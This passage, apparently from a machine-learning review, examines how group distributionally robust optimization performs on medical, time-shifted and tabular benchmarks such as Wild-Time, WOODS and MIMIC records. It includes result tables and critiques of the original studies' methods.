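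| Dataset and features | Standard training, accuracy | Group DRO, accuracy | Standard training, loss | Group DRO, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES, each group's own | 60.2 | 65.8 | 0.607 | 0.547 |
| NHANES, shared only | 65.0 | 66.5 | 0.551 | 0.523 |
| NHANES, none shared | 55.6 | 62.8 | 0.689 | 0.585 |
| Fed-Heart, each group's own | 74.6 | 75.0 | 0.579 | 0.589 |
| Fed-Heart, shared only | 64.4 | 65.9 | 0.628 | 0.619 |
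| Fed-Heart, none shared | 63.7 | 63.8 | 0.627 | 0.628 |
| EMBED, each group's own | 63.5 | 63.8 | 3.485 | 1.049 |
| EMBED, none shared | 63.3 | 60.0 | 3.217 | 1.004 |

Class balancing can't explain the NHANES gains, because the groups aren't defined by the outcome and the researchers gave the rarer class more weight under every method. But standard training did almost five points better with only the shared features than with a separate encoder for each group, so most of group DRO's 5.6-point gain may come from correcting a problem with the separate encoders. Two of the three groups each contain only about 16% of the participants, so their encoders have little influence on the average loss.

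On EMBED, group DRO reduced the worst-group loss from 3.485 to 1.049 without raising worst-group accuracy. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 3% and 35% for the correct answer. Apparently, the standard model was very confident in many of its wrong answers, and group DRO mainly reduced that confidence. Stopping training earlier or recalibrating the probabilities might also have reduced the loss, but the researchers evaluated every method after ten passes through the data.

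Group DRO also had a small tuning advantage. The researchers tried up to four step sizes for it and kept the one with the lowest worst-group validation loss, while standard training had no settings to tune. They report no significance tests for the comparisons with separate encoders, so the differences of less than a point on Fed-Heart could easily be noise.

An experiment on artificial data shows that group DRO can focus on the wrong group when a group's high loss comes from noise. The largest group had 4,000 patients with very noisy tests, so even the best possible model had a loss of 1.01 on it. The smallest had 100 patients with accurate tests and a best possible loss of 0.15. Group DRO focused on the largest group and brought its loss within 0.02 of the best possible, but the smallest group's loss remained 0.51 above the best possible for that group.

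Subtracting an estimate of each group's best loss reduced the largest gap to 0.39. Plain group DRO also helped when the smallest group had 30 patients and the largest had 20,000. It reduced the largest gap from 0.93 under standard training to 0.67, because the small group now had the highest loss too.

The subtraction was less reliable on real data, where the best loss is unknown. On Fed-Heart with each hospital's own features, the largest gap between a group's loss and its estimated best loss was 0.28 with the subtraction and 0.20 with plain group DRO. The estimates for small hospitals were very uncertain. For the Swiss hospital, with 123 patients, correcting for this uncertainty lowered the estimated best loss from 0.24 to 0.08.

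## Wild-Time and other tests on later data

In Wild-Time, every test set comes from later years than the training data. Group DRO scored lower than standard training on five of the six tasks, and the drops on satellite images and research-paper titles are far larger than the noise. It scored higher only on predicting deaths in hospital, by an amount well within the noise.

Yao and colleagues built the benchmark in 2022 from five datasets, one of which supplies two tasks.

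| Task | What the model predicts | Training years | Test years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Whether a high-school photo shows a male or a female student | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 |
| FMoW-Time | Which of 62 kinds of land use a satellite image shows | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | Whether a patient returns to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | Whether a patient dies in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
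| HuffPost | Which of 11 news categories a headline belongs to | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
| arXiv | Which of 172 research categories a paper's title belongs to | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 |

The hospital database gives dates only as three-year blocks to protect patients' privacy, so those two tasks have just two training periods and two test periods.

The main version of the benchmark uses this single split between past and future. A streaming version trains models on one period after another and, after each one, tests them on the next few periods, such as the next ten years of yearbook photos. This is closer to how organizations update a model already in use. Yao and colleagues plot the streaming results without listing the scores, and report that most agree with those from the single split.

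Wild-Time also trained standard models on data from all the years, to check whether the later examples are just harder. Scores on the later data rose by 4 to 18 points on five of the tasks. These gains may be inflated, because the test set contains every example from the later years and the models may have seen some of them in training. On readmission, the score fell from 61.3% to 57.2%, so it is unclear whether the 12-point gap between ID and OOD accuracy on that task has much to do with time.

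### Turning time into groups

Group DRO requires data divided into groups, but these data are labelled only by date. Yao and colleagues therefore use a version called GroupDRO-T, which slides a window of $L$ consecutive periods along the $T$ training periods and treats each window as a group, giving $T-L+1$ groups. With seven periods and windows of three, there are five groups (periods 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7), although the caption of the paper's diagram of this case gives the number as four.

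The overlap is meant to capture gradual change, but it underweights the first and last periods, because training draws equally from every window and each of those periods falls into only one. If all seven periods are the same size, the newest supplies 1/15 of the training draws instead of 1/7, while the middle one supplies 1/5. This could easily lower accuracy, since the newest period is often the most similar to the test data.

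The listed settings don't always follow the formula. FMoW-Time has 11 training years and three-year windows, which should give nine groups, but the settings list three. They list three and four groups for the hospital tasks, which have only two training periods.

### Scores on later years

The table gives OOD scores averaged over three runs, using AUROC for mortality and accuracy for the other tasks. The standard errors are calculated from the reported standard deviations.

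| Task | Standard training, average | GroupDRO-T, average | Difference (standard error) | Standard training, worst period | GroupDRO-T, worst period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.50 | 77.06 | −2.44 (3.7) | 63.09 | 60.96 |
| FMoW-Time | 54.07 | 43.87 | −10.20 (0.3) | 46.00 | 36.60 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 61.33 | 56.12 | −5.21 (3.2) | 59.46 | 53.12 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 72.89 | 76.88 | +3.99 (5.9) | 65.80 | 71.40 |
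| HuffPost | 70.42 | 69.53 | −0.89 (0.7) | 68.71 | 67.68 |
| arXiv | 45.94 | 39.06 | −6.88 (0.6) | 44.09 | 37.18 |

The worst-period scores show the same pattern as the averages, so GroupDRO-T didn't trade average accuracy for better results in the hardest year. GroupDRO-T's worst-period score on readmission, 54.69, is uncertain. The paper's detailed results give exactly the same score and standard deviation for CORAL-T, the version of CORAL with the same windows, probably because of a copying error.

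The 4-point gain on mortality is less than half the standard deviation of standard training on that task (8.96 points). The gain disappears when the windows don't overlap, where GroupDRO-T averages 72.78.

Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a third of the training data. GroupDRO-T again trailed standard training by 11 points on FMoW-Time and 6 on arXiv, and the gap on Yearbook grew to 17 points. The HuffPost scores are uninformative here because both methods fell to about 12%, little better than guessing among 11 categories.

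### What went wrong on FMoW-Time

The passage of time can't explain most of GroupDRO-T's 10-point loss on FMoW-Time, because it was already 11.5 points behind standard training on held-out images from the training years (46.6% vs. 58.1%). Training on images from all the years raised standard training's score by only 3.7 points, so the shift seems to lower accuracy by much less than GroupDRO-T does. On the WILDS version of this dataset, group DRO trailed by only 1.5 points, although the score there was accuracy in the worst region.

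GroupDRO-T's low score may be due to the order of training. According to the main text, Yao and colleagues trained it incrementally, one period at a time. Four other methods trained this way, including plain fine-tuning, each scored about 44% on FMoW-Time. If GroupDRO-T learned mostly from the last few years of its training data, the objective may have had little to do with its low score.

However, the rest of the evidence doesn't support this explanation very well:

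- The appendix says that, for the single split, each training batch came from the whole set of training years.
- CORAL-T reached 49.4%, although the main text describes its training in the same way.
- SimCLR and SwaV, which first train on images without labels, also scored about 45%. They had half as many updates with labels as the other methods, so a score near 44% can have other causes.
- On arXiv, the incremental methods scored about 50%, above standard training's 46%. GroupDRO-T scored 39%, so it evidently didn't share the benefit of training on the newest titles last.

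Yao and colleagues' ablations, which changed the groups, point to the sampling of years instead. FMoW-Time has 57,139 training images from 2010–2012 and 19,724 from the eight years before, so sampling all windows equally gives the older images much more weight. The last column shows the share of training draws that would come from 2010–2012 if the windows cover all 11 years.

| Groups | Average OOD accuracy | Worst year | Draws from 2010–2012 |
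|---|---|---|---|
| Single years | 42.5 | 35.2 | 27% |
| Overlapping windows of three years | 43.9 | 36.6 | 28% |
| Overlapping windows of two years | 45.2 | 37.0 | 27% |
| Non-overlapping windows of three years | 48.7 | 45.5 | 42% |
| None (standard training) | 54.1 | 46.0 | 74% |

Non-overlapping windows recovered almost half of the average loss and nearly all of the loss in the worst year, which fits the sampling explanation. Every method had 3,000 updates with batches of 64, or 192,000 draws, so standard training used each image about 2.5 times. With nine overlapping windows, training would use each image from 2002–2008 almost nine times and each image from 2010–2012 slightly less than once, so the model would see much less variety.

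Sampling probably isn't the only cause of GroupDRO-T's lower accuracy. CORAL-T used the same groups, but its accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 49.9% when the windows no longer overlapped. Regularization may also have contributed. According to the appendix, GroupDRO-T used a strong penalty and early stopping, but the FMoW-Time network had no $L_2$ penalty. If only GroupDRO-T had the strong penalty, the penalty could explain some of its lower accuracy.

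On arXiv, non-overlapping windows lowered GroupDRO-T's accuracy from 39.1% to 36.1%. It scored 4.0 points below standard training on held-out titles from the training years and 6.9 points below on later titles, so part of the 6.9-point gap is specific to the later years.

### Why the hardest past period can be a poor guide

Group DRO ignores the order of its groups, so it can't distinguish a rising trend from a falling one. Yao and colleagues give the example of the phrase "neural network attack", which used to be typical of computer security papers but became more common in machine learning. Suppose machine learning's share of the papers with this phrase was 20%, 35% and 50% in three past periods of equal size, and will be 65% in the next.

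Standard training predicts the average probability, 35%. Group DRO predicts 50%, because this gives a loss of 0.69 in all three periods and any other prediction would raise the highest loss. In the next period, Group DRO's loss is still 0.69, while standard training's is 0.83.

If the share falls from 50% to 35% to 20% instead, the next value on the trend is 5%. Group DRO still predicts 50%, because the three groups are the same as before. Its loss is again 0.69, but standard training's loss is now only 0.46. Group DRO did better in the first case only because the hardest past period happened to be the most recent. Sliding windows don't change this, because group DRO ignores their order too.

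A past period can also be hard for reasons that won't recur. Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily with time, either. On Yearbook, for example, models trained on photos up to 1970 were more accurate on photos from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. Yao and colleagues suggest that even features that reliably predict the label across several past years may stop doing so later.

### Time series in WOODS

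Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *WOODS*, tested group DRO on ten time-series datasets. One is an artificial dataset in which the future lies outside the range of the past. Each example is a video of four colored digits, and the task is to tell whether the sum of the current digit and the previous one is odd or even. In the three frames with labels, color matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, while the digits predict it correctly 75% of the time in all three.

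Models train on the first two frames and are tested on the third. Even if group DRO puts all its weight on the frame where color is right 80% of the time, color still predicts the label there better than the digits do. Group DRO and standard training both scored about 10%. Even when the researchers used test data to choose the models, group DRO reached only 24.8% and standard training 28.6%, while IRM reached 50.6%.

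Most of the real datasets in WOODS have test data from new sources rather than later dates. The table gives accuracy on domains that were not in the training data.

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | Sleep stage from brain recordings | Recording machines | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| SEDFx | Sleep stage from brain recordings | Age groups | 67.3 | 65.2 |
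| PCL | Imagined movement from brain recordings | Research groups | 64.3 | 64.8 |
| LSA64 | Word in a sign-language video | Signers | 53.4 | 46.3 |
| HHAR | Physical activity from motion sensors | Phones and watches | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Average | | | 66.4 | 64.5 |

Most of the 1.9-point difference comes from LSA64. On the other four datasets, group DRO averages less than a point below standard training, much as it did on DomainBed.

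Two other datasets use time to define the domains, but every domain occurs in training. In AusElec, the task is to forecast electricity use, and the domains are the twelve months plus holidays. AusElec should suit group DRO better than Wild-Time does, because holidays are rare but come back every year. But group DRO's forecasting error was 409, compared with 397 for standard training. When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues chose models by their worst domain instead of the average, the errors were 424 for group DRO and 404 for standard training. Both differences are within about 1.4 standard errors.

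The other dataset, IEMOCAP, is for recognizing emotions in conversations, and its domains are different changes of emotion. Group DRO scored 1.6 points below standard training when the researchers chose models by average accuracy, and 2.5 points above when they chose them by accuracy on the worst domain. Neither difference is larger than the noise, though the move from below to above is what one would expect from a method that targets the worst group.

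### Hospital records from later years

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) ran a more careful test on intensive-care records from the same hospital database as Wild-Time, training 20 networks for each combination of task and method, compared with Wild-Time's three. The tasks were to predict, four hours after admission, whether a patient would die within a week, stay more than three days, develop sepsis or need a ventilator.

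The training data covered 2008–2016, with each three-year block as a group, and the test data came from 2017–2019. Group DRO and the other robust methods were no better overall than standard training on the same years. A few methods did significantly better on some measures and others significantly worse, but the differences were small, ranging from −0.003 to 0.050 in AUROC. Since Guo and colleagues conclude that no method was more robust, positive values presumably mean standard training was ahead.

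The study reused the network settings from standard training and tuned only the strength of each robust method. This tuning tended to select low values that barely affected training. Higher values didn't improve the results, so the low values don't seem to explain the lack of gains.

Newer data helped more than any change of training objective. On the task where it helped most, standard training on 2008–2016 data gave an AUROC 0.049 higher than standard training on 2008–2010 data. Some of that gain may come from having more data, but on some tasks a model trained only on 2017–2019 data did better still, by up to 0.071, despite fewer training records.

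The effect was largest for sepsis. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 11 of 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019 develop sepsis. A model trained on 2008–2010 data would miss 5 of these cases and raise 32 false alarms. Adding data up to 2016 would reduce this to 3 missed cases and 29 false alarms.

Hospitals have seen this kind of decline. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* cites a widely used sepsis model that was developed on data from 2013–2015 and raised many false alarms when researchers evaluated it at Michigan Medicine on data from 2018–2019. The paper's method pretrains a network on many unlabeled health records and then adapts it to each prediction task.

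### Tables with dates

Recent work on tabular data has focused more on using the newest records well than on worst-case objectives. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, studied the choice of validation data on TabReD, a benchmark of timestamped tables. Researchers often reserve the most recent training records for validation because they resemble future test data, but the model then never trains on them.

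Choosing the validation records at random from the whole training period gave better results, though the results varied more between runs. In another comparison, Cai and Ye kept the validation and test sets fixed and changed only how close the training records were to the test period. Models trained on closer records performed better. This fits the poor results of GroupDRO-T, whose windows give the newest year less weight.

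Cai and Ye also criticize Wild-Time for splitting gradual change into separate domains. They instead give the model the date as an extra input, in a form that can represent both trends and repeating cycles. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) extends this by letting the date change how the model represents each feature, so a high value in a column can mean something different in later years.

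In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) prepare a model for such changes by pretraining a version of TabPFN on about 30 million artificial tables in which some causal relations between columns change over time. A second random model determines how these relations change, so the shifts can follow a pattern. Given a real table with dates, the pretrained model is designed to extrapolate the pattern of its shifts into the future. Group DRO instead trains one fixed model to do reasonably well in every past period.

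The new model's advantage was much larger on artificial data than on real data. On eight artificial datasets, it had an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.749 for the strongest alternative. On ten real datasets, the AUROCs were 0.822 and 0.820, a difference well within the error. Accuracy on the real data did improve, from 71.2% to 73.6%. Helli and colleagues say that the shifts in their artificial datasets were stronger on average, and that real shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate.

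They also tested methods from Wild-Time on these datasets. Standard training and SWA, which averages a network's parameters over the course of training, performed best, ahead of group DRO. On the real datasets, these two methods reached AUROCs of only about 0.72, probably because the tables were too small to train a network from scratch.

Training on only the newest data can also reduce performance. On the artificial datasets, CatBoost without dates had an AUROC of 0.613 when trained on all past periods and 0.684 when trained on only the last one. On the real datasets, training on only the last period lowered its AUROC from 0.794 to 0.752, because the older records were still similar enough to the test data to be worth keeping.
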